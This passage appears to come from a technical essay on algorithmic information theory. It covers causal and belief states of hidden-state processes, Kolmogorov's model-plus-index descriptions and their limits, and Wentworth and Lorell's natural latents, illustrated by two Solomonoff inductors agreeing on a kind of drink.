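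More data can't help us choose between the flag, the counter and the clock, just as it couldn't help us choose between the register and ticket programs for the coin. If the clock version is 20 bits longer than the flag version, its weight in the universal mixture M stays at about a millionth of the flag version's, no matter how many symbols arrive.

Whether a learner finds the causal states from limited data depends partly on how it searches. Shalizi and Shalizi tested an algorithm that starts by assigning all pasts to one state. It splits a state when a statistical test shows that a longer past changes the distribution of the next symbol. It then keeps splitting until the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. They compared it with a common method that uses hidden Markov models, which are sets of hidden states with probabilities for moving between them and emitting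 symbols. That method trains models with one to ten states and keeps the one that does best on fresh data.

On 1,000 symbols from the even process, the common method chose models with 5.6 states on average, against 2.2 for the splitting algorithm. With 10,000 symbols, both chose two states. Shalizi and Shalizi then measured how far each model's probabilities for ten-symbol strings were from the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average distance was 0.02 for the splitting algorithm and 1.15 for the common method, so the common method had found the right number of states but the wrong ones. Shalizi and Shalizi believe the common method would have done much better if its initial candidates had included models with the correct structure. Still, the splitting algorithm recovered A and B without starting from any description of them.

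### Generators and belief states

The hidden states and the causal states coincide in the even process, but not in general. *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) analyses the simple nonunifilar source, which also has two hidden states, A and B. From A, it always emits 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either emits 0 and stays in B or emits 1 and returns to A, with equal probability. "Nonunifilar" means that the hidden state and the emitted symbol together don't always determine the next hidden state. Here, after A emits a 0, the next state can be either A or B.

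A 1 reveals that the source is now in A. After n zeros since the last 1, the source is still in A with probability 1/(n + 1), and the next symbol is a 1 with probability

n / (2(n + 1))

For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, and it keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it. Since every n gives a different forecast, every n is a separate causal state. An exact predictor therefore needs infinitely many states, although the source has only two. By Marzen and Crutchfield's formula, the statistical complexity is about 2.71 bits, while the two hidden states have an entropy of one bit. Which model is simpler depends on whether we want to produce the data or predict them.

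Near-perfect prediction requires far fewer states than exact prediction. A predictor that counts zeros only up to ten has eleven states. Its predictions are wrong on about 0.3% of steps, and never by more than 0.046, but its state does not always determine the causal state.

The pair of probabilities for A and B is a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) calls it a "mixed state" and describes it as an observer's best guess about the hidden state. The observer can update it after each new symbol without going back over earlier ones. If the probabilities of A and B are a and b and a 0 arrives, their new probabilities are in the ratio a/2 : (a + b)/2. If a 1 arrives, A becomes certain. If A is certain at first, successive 0s lower its probability to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4.

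A belief state is therefore a running state that allows exact forecasts, so by the earlier argument it determines the causal state. It can also contain distinctions that don't affect the forecasts, for example if the generator has two hidden states that behave identically. According to *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets* (2020), the belief states that persist in the long run correspond exactly to the causal states once equivalent belief states are merged.

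An observer who begins watching the even process partway through starts with a belief state of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. A 1 changes this to 1/2 and 1/2, and a second 1 changes it back. The first 0 makes A certain, and from then on the observer always knows the state. An exact predictor that starts with no 0 in its history therefore needs two extra states. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls states like these transient, because a predictor may pass through them early on but never returns.

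Usually the uncertainty about the hidden state doesn't disappear. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) shows that nonunifilar sources with finitely many hidden states generically have uncountably many causal states, and that their statistical complexity is then infinite. One example is the mess3 process. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) estimates its causal states from data. Researchers have since found belief states for processes of this kind inside trained transformers.

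### Hidden states that no predictor can recover

A generator's hidden state can even contain information that isn't in the past symbols. Suppose that each symbol in a binary sequence repeats the previous one with probability 0.55. A predictor has to store the last symbol, which takes one bit. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) discusses a generator for such sequences known as the Löhr model. After each symbol, the model's next state is set at random, with probability 0.1 to print the same symbol again and otherwise to flip a fair coin. It is in its three states, "print 0", "print 1" and "flip", 5%, 5% and 90% of the time, so their entropy is only 0.57 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues found a two-state generator that needs even less, about 0.44 bits by their formulas.

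When the Löhr model is in its "print 0" state, the next symbol is certain to be 0, but someone who has seen only the past can give it a probability of at most 0.55, because the state includes a random choice that hasn't yet affected the data. A predictor may therefore fail to recover the "true" hidden state of a source without being defective. Ruebeck and colleagues observe that people often give the states of a hidden Markov model more explanatory weight than a variable that merely produces the right correlations.

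M's programs include generators of this kind, and because of how M combines them, belief states occur in an unusual place. One such program generates the simple nonunifilar source by reading one random bit per symbol. In A, it prints 0, then stays if the bit is 0 or moves to B if the bit is 1. In B, it prints 0 and stays if the bit is 0, or prints 1 and returns to A if the bit is 1. Suppose the source has just emitted a 1, which leaves it in A, and then emits three zeros. Of the eight possible three-bit inputs, only 000, 001, 010 and 100 produce those zeros. The program ends in A on the first and in B on the other three.

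M gives the four inputs equal weight, so A gets 1/4 of the total, which matches the formula 1/(n + 1). Each run of the program has one definite hidden state and stores no probability for it. The belief state exists only as the division of weight among the runs. It still affects M's forecasts, since three of the four runs will each print a 1 half the time, so the probability of a 1 is 3/8.

### Applying the four tests to causal states

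Any predictor that keeps the whole history, as M does, passes the recovery test trivially, so recovering the causal state from forecasts alone is a more informative test. For the even process, the correct probability of a 1 is 1/2 in state A and 1 in state B, so we can read any forecast above 3/4 as B and any other as A. We misread the state only when M's forecast is off by at least 1/4, which adds at least 1/16 to its total squared error, and Solomonoff's bound limits that total. If the shortest description of the even process took 100 bits, the expected number of misreadings over the whole infinite sequence would be at most about 550, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the process. For some other processes, we need forecasts of more than one symbol. In the process with two random bits and a comparison, we need the joint forecast of the next two symbols to recover the first bit.

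Recovering a generator's hidden state is less straightforward because the answer depends on which generator we assume. For the simple nonunifilar source, if the forecast probability of a 1 is f, the two-state generator is in state A with probability 1 − 2f. But a program without states A and B can produce the same data by counting zeros and drawing each symbol from the formula for n zeros. The forecasts give us no reason to prefer either generator.

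Exact predictors agree on the causal state even if they store quite different things. Each one's state determines the causal state, and if two predictors both use the minimum memory, their states match one to one. The theorem doesn't cover their surplus variables. The counter's n and the clock's s are each useful in their own program, but we can't calculate either from the other program's memory. Translating the coin's θ took unlimited flips, but in the even process both predictors can identify the state exactly after a single 0. Approximate predictors may agree less, because they can merge different pasts.

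Whether a separate part represents the state depends on the program. The flag is a part that one can inspect, flip or connect to something else. In the clock program, flipping either bit has the same effect on forecasts as flipping the flag, but reading one bit gives no information about the state. A program that stores the whole history and counts back to the last 0 at every step has no lasting part that corresponds to the state. A separate part is even harder to find in M, because a belief state can be spread over many runs of many programs.

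Flipping the flag changes the forecast for a 1 from 1/2 to certainty or the reverse, and the effect lasts until the next 0. Because the flag records the causal state, it is sufficient for every prediction about this process, including when the next 0 will come. It is less helpful when the source changes. Suppose a new process emits ones in runs whose length is a multiple of three. The counter program stores the number of ones, which is more than the even process requires, so it only needs to divide n by 3 instead of 2. The flag program needs a new variable because the flag can't distinguish one 1 from three.

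## Whether the shortest program for one string separates its regularity from its noise

Causal states belong to a process whose probabilities we know. Often we have only one string of data and don't know what produced it, so the natural place to look for regularities is the string's shortest program. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski says this program can be "an incomprehensible mess", because the mathematics is only about compression. Demski suspects that many people who work with Kolmogorov complexity imagine the program as something like a beautiful scientific theory of the data.

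Simple examples support the view that the shortest program separates a string's regularity from its noise, since a loop that prints a thousand 9s is a good theory of that string. Demski instead compares the shortest program to arithmetic coding, a standard compression method that gets extremely close to the ideal code length but produces bits that nobody can read, even when the original file is orderly.

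### Shortest programs cannot be compressed

Let p be a shortest program for x, and let c be the length of the instruction "run the program that follows, then run whatever it outputs". Suppose some program q outputs p and is more than c bits shorter than p. Putting the instruction in front of q gives a program for x of length(q) + c bits, which is shorter than p. This contradicts the assumption that p is a shortest program for x, so K(p) ≥ length(p) − c.

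A long shortest program therefore looks like a series of fair coin flips. If 70% of its bits were ones, for example, we could shorten it by almost 12%, as with the biased coin. It can't contain comments or the same long subroutine twice. Nobody could find a concept in it by looking for patterns in its text.

The proof doesn't cover what happens when the program runs. The loop that prints 9s has no spare text, yet it keeps a counter as it runs. A shortest program might first unpack itself into a long, well-organised program with a register for each disease and then run that, or it might never hold anything we would recognise. Incompressibility is compatible with both, so it supports Demski's view only of the program's text.

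A shortest program for x can also carry information that is hard to get from x. Its length is K(x), which no algorithm can compute from x in general. For most strings, knowing this length adds almost nothing to knowing x. But *Left computably enumerable reals and initial segment complexity* (2022) shows that for some strings, x and K(x) together are enough to solve the halting problem for programs up to a certain length, that is, to tell which of them eventually stop.

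### Splitting a description into a model and an index

K(x) is a single number that mixes the structure in x with the randomness in x, as *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) points out. In the 1970s the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate them. We describe x by first giving a model, which is a finite set S of strings that contains x, and then an index, which is the position of x in a list of the members of S. The model costs K(S) bits, the length of the shortest program that prints the whole list and stops. The index costs log₂ |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. Model and index together determine x, so

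K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂ |S|

up to a term of the order of log n for strings of n bits. Most results in this theory ignore terms of that size.

The program that lists a model's members needs to stop when the list is complete. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, consider models given by programs that list the members of a set without indicating that the list is complete. With such models, the set of all strings with complexity at most k would be a good model for every string of complexity k.

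*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) illustrates the split with strings that have n bits and k ones. Let x be a string of 10,000 bits with 7,000 ones and no other regularity, like the longer series of coin flips discussed earlier. The table compares four models for x, leaving out the bits that specify its length and assuming that each half of x contains 3,500 ones.

| Model | Cost of model | Cost of index | Total |
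|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 bits | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Those with 7,000 ones | 13 | 8,806 | 8,819 |
| Those with 7,000 ones and the same first half as x | 4,419 | 4,400 | 8,819 |
| Only x | 8,819 | 0 | 8,819 |

Specifying the count of ones takes 13 bits because there are 10,001 possible counts. The total of 8,819 bits is also the code length of this string under Laplace's rule, because the rule makes every count equally likely, and every arrangement equally likely given the count.

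If x has no other regularity, no description of it is much shorter than 8,819 bits, so the last three models in the table all reach the minimum. A model whose total is within some small allowance of the minimum is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x. The set that contains only x always qualifies. For this reason, *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) corrects the common statement that the best hypothesis has the smallest total. The aim should be a simple model whose total is close to the minimum. A minimal sufficient statistic is one with the smallest K(S). Here it seems to be the set of strings with 7,000 ones, which puts the frequency in the model and the noise in the index.

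The same set is a bad model for 7,000 ones followed by 3,000 zeros. A very short program prints that string, so an index of 8,806 bits is far too long.

Kolmogorov's structure function records the whole trade-off. For each α, it gives the cost of the shortest index that a model of at most α bits allows:

h_x(α) = min { log₂ |S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }

For the coin string, it drops from 10,000 to 8,806 by α = 13. After that it falls by one bit for each extra bit of α, reaching 0 at α = 8,819. In this second range, a longer model only moves noise from the index into the model.

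Moshe Koppel introduced a closely related quantity, sophistication, in 1988. Koppel's models are programs that halt on every input. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such program P that outputs x on some input D, where the lengths of P and D add up to at most K(x) + c for a chosen allowance c. *Meaningful Information* describes sophistication as the algorithmic version of a minimal sufficient statistic. If P did not have to halt on every input, it could be an interpreter for the universal machine, with D the shortest program for x, and every string would have the same small sophistication.

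Sophistication depends on the allowance c, sometimes drastically. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that for some strings, a slight increase in c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length, so these strings have no single boundary between structure and noise.

### Strings that no simple model fits

Vereshchagin and Shen prove that some strings have no good simple model. Fewer than 2^3,001 sets have both complexity at most 3,000 and at most 2^6,900 members, so together these sets contain fewer than 2^9,901 strings. Some strings of 10,000 bits are therefore in none of them. Let u be the first such string in alphabetical order.

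We could find u by running all programs of up to 3,000 bits and collecting the sets they print, if we knew when to stop. If we know which of these programs runs longest before halting, we can stop when it halts, because any program still running then will never halt. That program has at most 3,000 bits, so K(u) is at most about 3,000. K(u) can't be much less, because then the set containing only u would be among the sets we collected.

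Any model for u that can be described in 3,000 bits or fewer needs an index of more than 6,900 bits, which is over twice the length of u's shortest program. The only sufficient statistics for u are therefore about as complex as u itself, so even the minimal one does not summarise u.

Such strings are rare in practice because they contain information about which programs halt. The longest-running program, used above to describe u, is an example of such information. According to Vereshchagin and Shen, the probability that any given randomised program outputs an n-bit string with no adequate model of about α bits is at most 2^(−α) times a factor that grows polynomially with n.

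### When the model is about halting programs

*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) expresses the hope behind sufficient statistics, which is that the simplest sufficient model should display all the relevant properties of the data and nothing more. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) claims that sophistication captures the difference between "interesting" and "random" information more cleanly than any other measure. If these claims were right, we could reasonably call the minimal sufficient statistic the concept that the string contains.

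Another construction undermines this hope. For some number m, we run all programs of at most m bits in parallel and list their outputs, without repeats, in the order they appear. Let Ω_m be the number of strings the list will eventually contain. Suppose Ω_m is 13, which is 8 + 4 + 1, or 1101 in binary. We cut the list into three pieces, which contain the first eight strings, the next four and the last one. If x is the tenth string, its piece consists of strings 9 to 12. The leading bits 11 are enough to specify this piece, since they guarantee that at least twelve strings will appear. We can therefore run the programs until twelve strings have appeared and take the last four.

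A piece with 2^s members takes about m − s bits to describe as a model, and a string's index within the piece takes another s bits, for a total of about m bits. If m equals K(x), the piece that contains x is a sufficient statistic for x, even though we found it without looking for any regularity in x.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, report that pieces of this kind are as good as any other models. For every model of x, some piece takes no more bits to describe and gives a total description of x that is no longer, up to logarithmic terms. A piece that takes i bits to describe also contains essentially the same information as Ω_i, a number that determines which programs of up to roughly i bits halt. Ω_i depends on the universal machine and on i, but not on x.

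The problem extends beyond artificial models. If the structure function drops steeply just before it reaches the minimum total, all minimal sufficient statistics for x contain nearly the same information, which is the information in Ω_i and little else.

Vereshchagin and Shen imagine digitising an old, scratched recording. Ideally, the model would specify the original music and the general character of the noise, leaving the individual scratches to the index. But two quite different recordings could have minimal sufficient statistics with the same information, which they say in their survey "looks like a failure."

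Most real data probably don't have this problem, but only because their models contain almost nothing. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, uses a bound under which the size of a minimal sufficient statistic of x is, up to logarithmic terms, at most the amount of information x contains about which programs halt. Epstein combines this bound with Leonid Levin's independence postulate, which implies that strings we can find in the physical world contain hardly any such information. If the postulate is true, any data we ever collect have a minimal sufficient statistic of trivial size.

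The split counts as noise anything that is arbitrary given a simple rule, even if it is very useful for prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter's sequence, which repeats one image of a million bits, is an example. The set of all sequences that repeat some block of a million bits has a very short description, and picking out the right sequence takes an index of a million bits. If the image has no shorter description, the combined length is minimal and the entire image counts as noise, yet M uses the image to predict every later repetition.

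Even the coin string is a weaker success than it seemed. The piece that contains it is, roughly, a large set of strings that compress to about 8,819 bits. Describing this set doesn't require a count of ones. Yet describing the set and then locating the string within it takes as few bits as doing the same with the set of strings that have 7,000 ones, up to logarithmic terms that the theory ignores. The 13 bits that specify the count are also a logarithmic term.

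*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that although highly sophisticated strings exist, we can't identify a specific one. This follows from Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which limits the complexity that a formal system can prove a particular string has. The limit is typically at most a few thousand bits, compared with the terabytes of information in frontier AI models. The paper attributes much of the difficulty to allowing programs unlimited computation, and argues for a measure that bounds it.

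### Strong models

As a possible repair, Vereshchagin and Shen discuss a stricter criterion for when two objects contain the same information. The usual criterion is that a short program turns each into the other. By this criterion the string u and its shortest program are nearly equivalent, but statistically they are very different. The program is incompressible, so it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, which is a very simple model, while no simple model fits u.

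Such a change is possible because the interpreter that turns the program into u doesn't halt on every input. If a program f does halt on every input, we can apply it to each member of a simple model for y and get a simple model for f(y). The total conditional complexity CT(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into S and halts on every input. S is a strong model for x if CT(S | x) is small.

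A strong model is essentially one class in a simple classification of all strings. Given a short program that halts on every input, we can group strings according to what it outputs. Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, uses this to write the description in three parts:

K(x) ≤ K(classification) + K(class | classification) + log₂ |class|

again up to logarithmic terms. For the coin string, the classification is by number of ones, the class is 7,000, and the last term is the index of 8,806 bits. This is closer to a latent variable than a bare set is, because the classification acts as a variable and the class as its value.

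The stricter criterion excludes some of the bad models. Vereshchagin and Shen present Alexey Milovanov's example of a string made of y, which resembles u, followed by a random string z of the same length. The natural model consists of all strings that start with y and continue in any way. This model is strong, since a simple program can keep the first half of any string and let the second half vary. Some pieces of the list have similar complexity and size, but none is strong. So in this case, the criterion selects the model that keeps y and discards the noise.

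Other strings have no suitable strong model. For some strings of 9,000 bits with a complexity of about 6,000, there is a sufficient statistic that takes 3,000 bits to describe and leaves an index of 3,000. But if a program of up to 3,000 bits halts on every input, any model it computes from such a string differs from those figures by nearly 3,000 bits, in either its description length or its index. Vereshchagin and Shen call these strings "strange".

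For ordinary data, the repair makes little difference. Any model with a very short description is strong, because a short program can ignore its input and print the model. The set of strings that compress to about 8,819 bits is therefore as strong a model for the coin flips as the set of strings with 7,000 ones.

Epstein concludes that we can separate a model from noise only if we substantially limit which models we allow, for instance to Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of previous ones. This limit makes the theory much more practical, but whoever chooses the allowed models decides in advance what kinds of regularity the theory can find. Banerjee studies classifications that come from symmetries and finds that some strings have a very simple sufficient model, but no sufficient model from linear symmetries that is much simpler than the string itself. Banerjee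 also shows that any collection of symmetry hypotheses small enough to search will miss some simple structure.

### One block of regularity

Even if the split works and the model contains everything regular about the data, the model's shortest description is a shortest program, so it is incompressible by the same proof as before. Demski's objection therefore applies to it as it did to the shortest program for x.

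Suppose a string has 7,000 ones in its first 10,000 bits, 2,000 ones in the next 10,000, and no other regularity. We would naturally describe it by two features, the number of ones in each half. We could also specify the same set of strings by giving the total number of ones, 9,000, and how many more the first half has than the second, 5,000. The two descriptions differ in length by at most a small constant. Since a model is just a set, the theory gives no reason to prefer the pair (7,000, 2,000) to the pair (9,000, 5,000), or to a single number that encodes both values.

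One string can have several sufficient statistics, but each models the whole string rather than a part of it. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* gives the example of a picture with a hierarchy of sufficient statistics, each a model of the whole picture. Vereshchagin and Shen describe a random string with two rival models, the set of all strings with the same left half and the set of all strings with the same right half. Both are sufficient and take the same number of bits to describe, yet they share no information. A simpler model, the set of all strings of that length, is also sufficient. It is an open question whether we can always merge two strong sufficient statistics that overlap only slightly into a simpler strong one.

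To get several concepts, we need a criterion besides short total length. Natural latents use the information that several strings share, and condensation divides a description by which questions each part helps answer.

### Sufficient statistics under the four tests

The count of ones easily passes the recovery test, since a short program computes it from x. Short programs can also recover the pieces of the list, but they may run for an extremely long time, and we have no general way to find them. Vereshchagin and Shen report that no algorithm can estimate the complexity of a minimal sufficient statistic to within a tenth of the string's length, even when given both x and K(x). So a concept can be recoverable in principle even though nobody could recover it in practice.

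A model is separate from the index, because we can keep the model and change the index to get other strings of the same sort. We can't separate the parts of the model itself this way. M adds to the problem because it includes many splits of the same string. Each sufficient statistic gives a program that combines it with the index, and these programs are all about as long as the shortest program for x. The program that counts ones and the program that cuts up a list of outputs can therefore have comparable weights.

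Under the condition about a steep drop, any two minimal sufficient statistics for x contain almost the same information, but a statistic found for a completely different string might contain it too. Agreement is therefore too weak a test, since facts about halting that have nothing to do with the data can satisfy it. Strong models do better, because a short program that halts on every input can compute a strong minimal sufficient statistic from any other sufficient statistic. It is unknown whether the same holds for statistics that are minimal only among the strong ones.

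Vladimir V'yugin showed that, up to logarithmic terms, the structure function h_x(α) is the smallest total loss, in bits, that a predictor with a program of at most α bits can have on x. For the coin string, the set with 7,000 ones corresponds to a predictor that treats the flips as tickets drawn without replacement from a box of 7,000 ones and 3,000 zeros. It loses 8,806 bits over the whole string, and then the box is empty, so it has no forecast for the next flip. Making one requires assuming that the rate of 7,000 in 10,000 will continue, which the set doesn't imply. M can forecast the next flip because many of its programs keep printing after x ends.

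## How two Solomonoff inductors could agree on a kind of drink

A single string can be split into regularity and noise in many ways. With several strings, we can also look for what they have in common. John Wentworth and David Lorell take this approach in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. Their example has a customer and a bartender who are both Solomonoff inductors, meaning agents that predict by Solomonoff induction. The customer, in a foreign bar, points at another patron's unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, and the customer says yes. The drink that arrives is what the customer expected.

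They managed this after exchanging only a couple of examples, which is puzzling because there are 4,140 ways to sort even eight drinks into groups. If the bartender sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer might expect something blue and get something pink.

Wentworth and Lorell complain that the theory of shortest descriptions is little help here, because it typically treats programs as black boxes, and any categories would be inside the program. Two-part descriptions do show some internal structure, but they only separate a model from an index.

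### Two conditions on a latent string

Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings that describe the individual drinks, such as image files. A machine T takes two inputs, a latent string Λ that is the same for every drink and a string φᵢ that is specific to drink i, and prints xᵢ. Wentworth and Lorell impose two conditions on Λ:

- Mediation: length(Λ) + length(φ₁) + … + length(φₙ) is within ε bits of the shortest total that produces all the drinks.
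- Redundancy: for each drink i taken alone, some φ′ᵢ makes length(Λ) + length(φ′ᵢ) come within ε′ bits of the shortest total that produces xᵢ.

Mediation means that Λ must contain everything the drinks share, because otherwise the description would have to include it more than once. Redundancy excludes everything else, because if Λ contained a detail that drink 3 lacks, using Λ to describe drink 3 alone would waste bits. A string that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

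Suppose a 1,000-bit generator specifies what this kind of drink is like, and each drink has 200 bits of noise, such as the positions of the bubbles. One drink then takes 1,200 bits to describe, and three drinks take 1,600 because the generator appears only once. The table compares five candidates for Λ, assuming that the generator has no shorter description and that each drink reveals all of it.

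| Λ contains | Length of Λ | Drink 2 alone | All three drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Half the generator | 500 | 1,200 | 2,600 |
| The generator | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| The generator and drink 1's noise | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| The generator and all the noise | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Only the generator reaches the minimum in both columns. These figures leave out overhead, such as the bits that mark where one piece ends and the next begins. Overhead could matter for strings this short, but it would hardly matter for photographs of millions of bits.

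### Why two natural latents must agree

The main theorem concerns two latent strings for the same drinks on the same machine. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where K(Λ′ | Λ) is the length of the shortest program that turns Λ into Λ′, x stands for all the drinks together, and O(…) allows for a constant factor. In the table, the first three candidates satisfy redundancy and the last three satisfy mediation. We can compute any of the first three from any of the last three.

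The proof needs only two drinks. The version here is close to a reader's shorter proof for random variables, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, which carries over to strings almost unchanged.

Mediation implies that, given Λ, the two drinks have almost nothing left in common. If a joint description of both drinks given Λ were 50 bits shorter than φ₁ and φ₂ together, then Λ followed by that description would produce both drinks in 50 fewer bits than Λ, φ₁ and φ₂ do. Mediation allows a saving of at most ε bits.

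Redundancy makes Λ′ and φ′₁ together a nearly shortest program for x₁. Few programs of about that length print x₁, so a short search program can find this one from x₁, and so recover Λ′. The search program runs all programs of the right length in parallel and stops at, say, the third one to print x₁ and halt. Specifying the length takes about log K(x₁) bits, and specifying which program to stop at takes about ε′ bits. The same search works with x₂, so each drink nearly determines Λ′.

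Now let d be K(Λ′ | Λ), the number of bits in Λ′ that we can't get from Λ. Given Λ, we can describe both drinks by first using d bits to describe Λ′. Each drink determines Λ′, so having Λ′ shortens the rest of each drink's description by d bits. The joint description includes those d bits only once, so it is d bits shorter than the two separate descriptions combined. But mediation allows almost no such reduction, so d must be small. With the errors included, d is at most about ε + 2ε′, plus logarithmic terms.

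If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents, the theorem applies in both directions, and a short program can compute each from the other. So the customer's latent string and the bartender's contain nearly the same information, even though they may look quite different. A short program can still be extremely slow, however, and the search in the proof may have to run every program of 1,200 bits.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves the counterpart for random variables. In its setting, two agents assign the same probabilities to some observations but explain them with different latent variables. If one agent's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that the other agent could use to account for all the dependence among the observations. The converse also holds. The other agent might use the first observation as a latent, much as the table's fourth candidate uses all of drink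 1, including its noise. To guarantee translation, an agent therefore needs a latent that each observation determines by itself, which is the redundancy condition.

Their worked example uses a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the batches are independent once we know it. The majority outcome, heads or tails, nearly satisfies redundancy, because if we know only one batch, our uncertainty about the majority in the other averages 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within 0.12 bits. But neither is a natural latent, because a single batch doesn't determine the bias exactly, and the majority captures less than one of the nearly four bits of information that the batches share.

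An earlier version of the theory allowed latents like the bias by weakening the redundancy condition, so that leaving out part of the data only had to leave the estimate of the latent roughly unchanged, but it also gave weaker guarantees of agreement. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of this looser kind exists, a strict one does too. In an update to the post version of *Natural Latents*, they report a fatal flaw in that proof, and the problem is still open.

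### Sorting eight drinks into kinds

A real bar serves more than one kind of drink. Wentworth and Lorell imagine eight drinks in three groups: drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7; drinks 3 and 4; and drinks 6 and 8. Each group has a different string as a natural latent. Drinks from different groups are independent, so the shortest description of them together is no shorter than describing them separately.

With the same numbers as before, two drinks of the same kind take 1,400 bits to describe together, while two drinks of different kinds take 2,400. An inductor can therefore link every two drinks that take fewer bits to describe together than separately, and the connected clusters are the kinds. Describing all eight drinks together takes 4,600 bits, which covers three generators and the noise for each of the eight drinks, compared with 9,600 bits to describe them separately.

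If such a grouping exists, it is the only one, because drinks that share information must be in the same group and independent drinks must be in different groups. The customer and the bartender therefore arrive at the same three groups without speaking, and by the corollary they find equivalent latent strings for each group. The customer then only needs to point at drink 7 to indicate which group they want.

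The bartender makes the new drink by combining the right generator with fresh noise. A customer with an equivalent generator can describe the result in about 200 bits. If the bartender brought a different kind of drink, the customer would need about 1,200 bits even with the generator, so the mistake would be obvious.

This solution requires drinks of different kinds to be exactly or nearly independent. Wentworth and Lorell don't work out whether the grouping is still unique when drinks of different kinds share a little information. If a beer and a wine shared 30 bits, the two inductors would have to agree that 30 bits is too few to put them in one group. Mistakes about single drinks matter less, because any two correctly grouped drinks determine their group's latent string.

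### What the customer and the bartender already share

The customer and the bartender both see the world as a collection of separate drinks, and they have the same string for each one. Wentworth and Lorell call this their "most egregious simplification". Suppose that every table has one beer and one wine on it, and that the bartender treats a whole table as one object. One table takes 2,400 bits and two tables take 2,800, so the bartender finds a natural latent of 2,000 bits for the pair of drinks. A customer who pointed at a beer would then get a wine as well. In the version for random variables, Wentworth and Lorell still assume that the agents can agree on some way to divide what they observe.

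Natural latents may also not exist. Suppose that drinks 1 and 2 come in the same unusual glass, while drinks 2 and 3 contain the same liquid. To satisfy mediation, Λ has to contain both the glass and the liquid. But drink 1 doesn't reveal the liquid and drink 3 doesn't reveal the glass, so Λ fails redundancy. According to a reply in the comments under the post, a natural latent of a set of strings is also natural for any subset of two or more, because it exists only if anything two of the strings share is present in all of them, which is not true of most sets of strings. Condensation handles the overlapping glass and liquid more easily because it allows several parts that each belong to some of the data.

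Drinks of different kinds aren't independent either, since all are liquids in containers. If 600 of each generator's 1,000 bits describe glasses and liquids in general, a beer and a wine share 600 bits, and all eight drinks fall into one group with no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the inductors measure description length relative to background knowledge. If T already has access to the 600 bits, each generator takes only 400 more, and the three kinds are independent again.

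However, the background must not contain too much. A bartender presumably knows how to make the drink. If the recipe is in the background, each beer takes just 200 bits and two take 400, so the beers no longer share anything that would need a latent string. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have each agent use only knowledge that it expects the other to have, so the bartender has to set the recipe aside. They guess that natural latents also organise most background knowledge, which would let the agents coordinate on that too. This would extend the explanation, but it gives no reason to expect the agents to agree on the earliest layer of that knowledge.

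### Examples and values

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, reviewed *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* and found the mathematical result interesting. Because the theory also works for Kolmogorov complexity, Kosoy thought it more likely that natural latents are useful for understanding agents, and less likely that they are a by-product of using a particular kind of probabilistic model. Kosoy's main criticism was that the post includes no rigorous examples and no proof that natural latents of strings exist.

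Kosoy suggested a construction that might fill the gap. A complex program Λ that halts on every input runs on several long random strings, and its outputs are the data. Kosoy conjectured that, with high probability, Λ is a natural latent of the outputs.

The conjecture needs a further condition. Consider a program that returns its input unchanged unless the input begins with a particular random string of 1,000 bits. The program has to contain that string, so it is complex. But a random input almost never begins with the string, so the outputs are noise and contain no information about the program. Including the program in their description adds about 1,000 unnecessary bits, and both conditions fail.

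The construction works if each output reveals the program. The simplest case is a set of strings that all begin with the same 1,000 random bits, each followed by 200 random bits of its own. With high probability, describing one string takes about 1,200 bits and describing three takes about 1,600, apart from overhead, so the common beginning is a natural latent. This shows that natural latents of strings exist, but the common beginning is more like a serial number than a concept, and the theorem applies equally to both. It remains to be shown that real data, such as pictures of drinks, have natural latents that match the categories people use.

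Kosoy also argues that people's categories depend partly on their values, because some features matter far more than others for decisions. Suppose alcohol-free beer looks like ordinary beer except for one bit in the description of the label. The two share the other 999 bits of the generator, so both inductors group them together and treat the differing bit as noise. A customer who must avoid alcohol may then get the wrong drink, even though the customer and the bartender agree about the category.

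Kosoy thinks rate-distortion theory might partly capture this. It studies the shortest descriptions that keep the error below some limit, and the user decides how serious each error is. A customer who considered mistakes about alcohol very serious would need a description that keeps the bit about alcohol. But customers who care about different things would then have different categories, and the bartender would need to know something about the customer's values to bring the right drink.

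### When the machines differ

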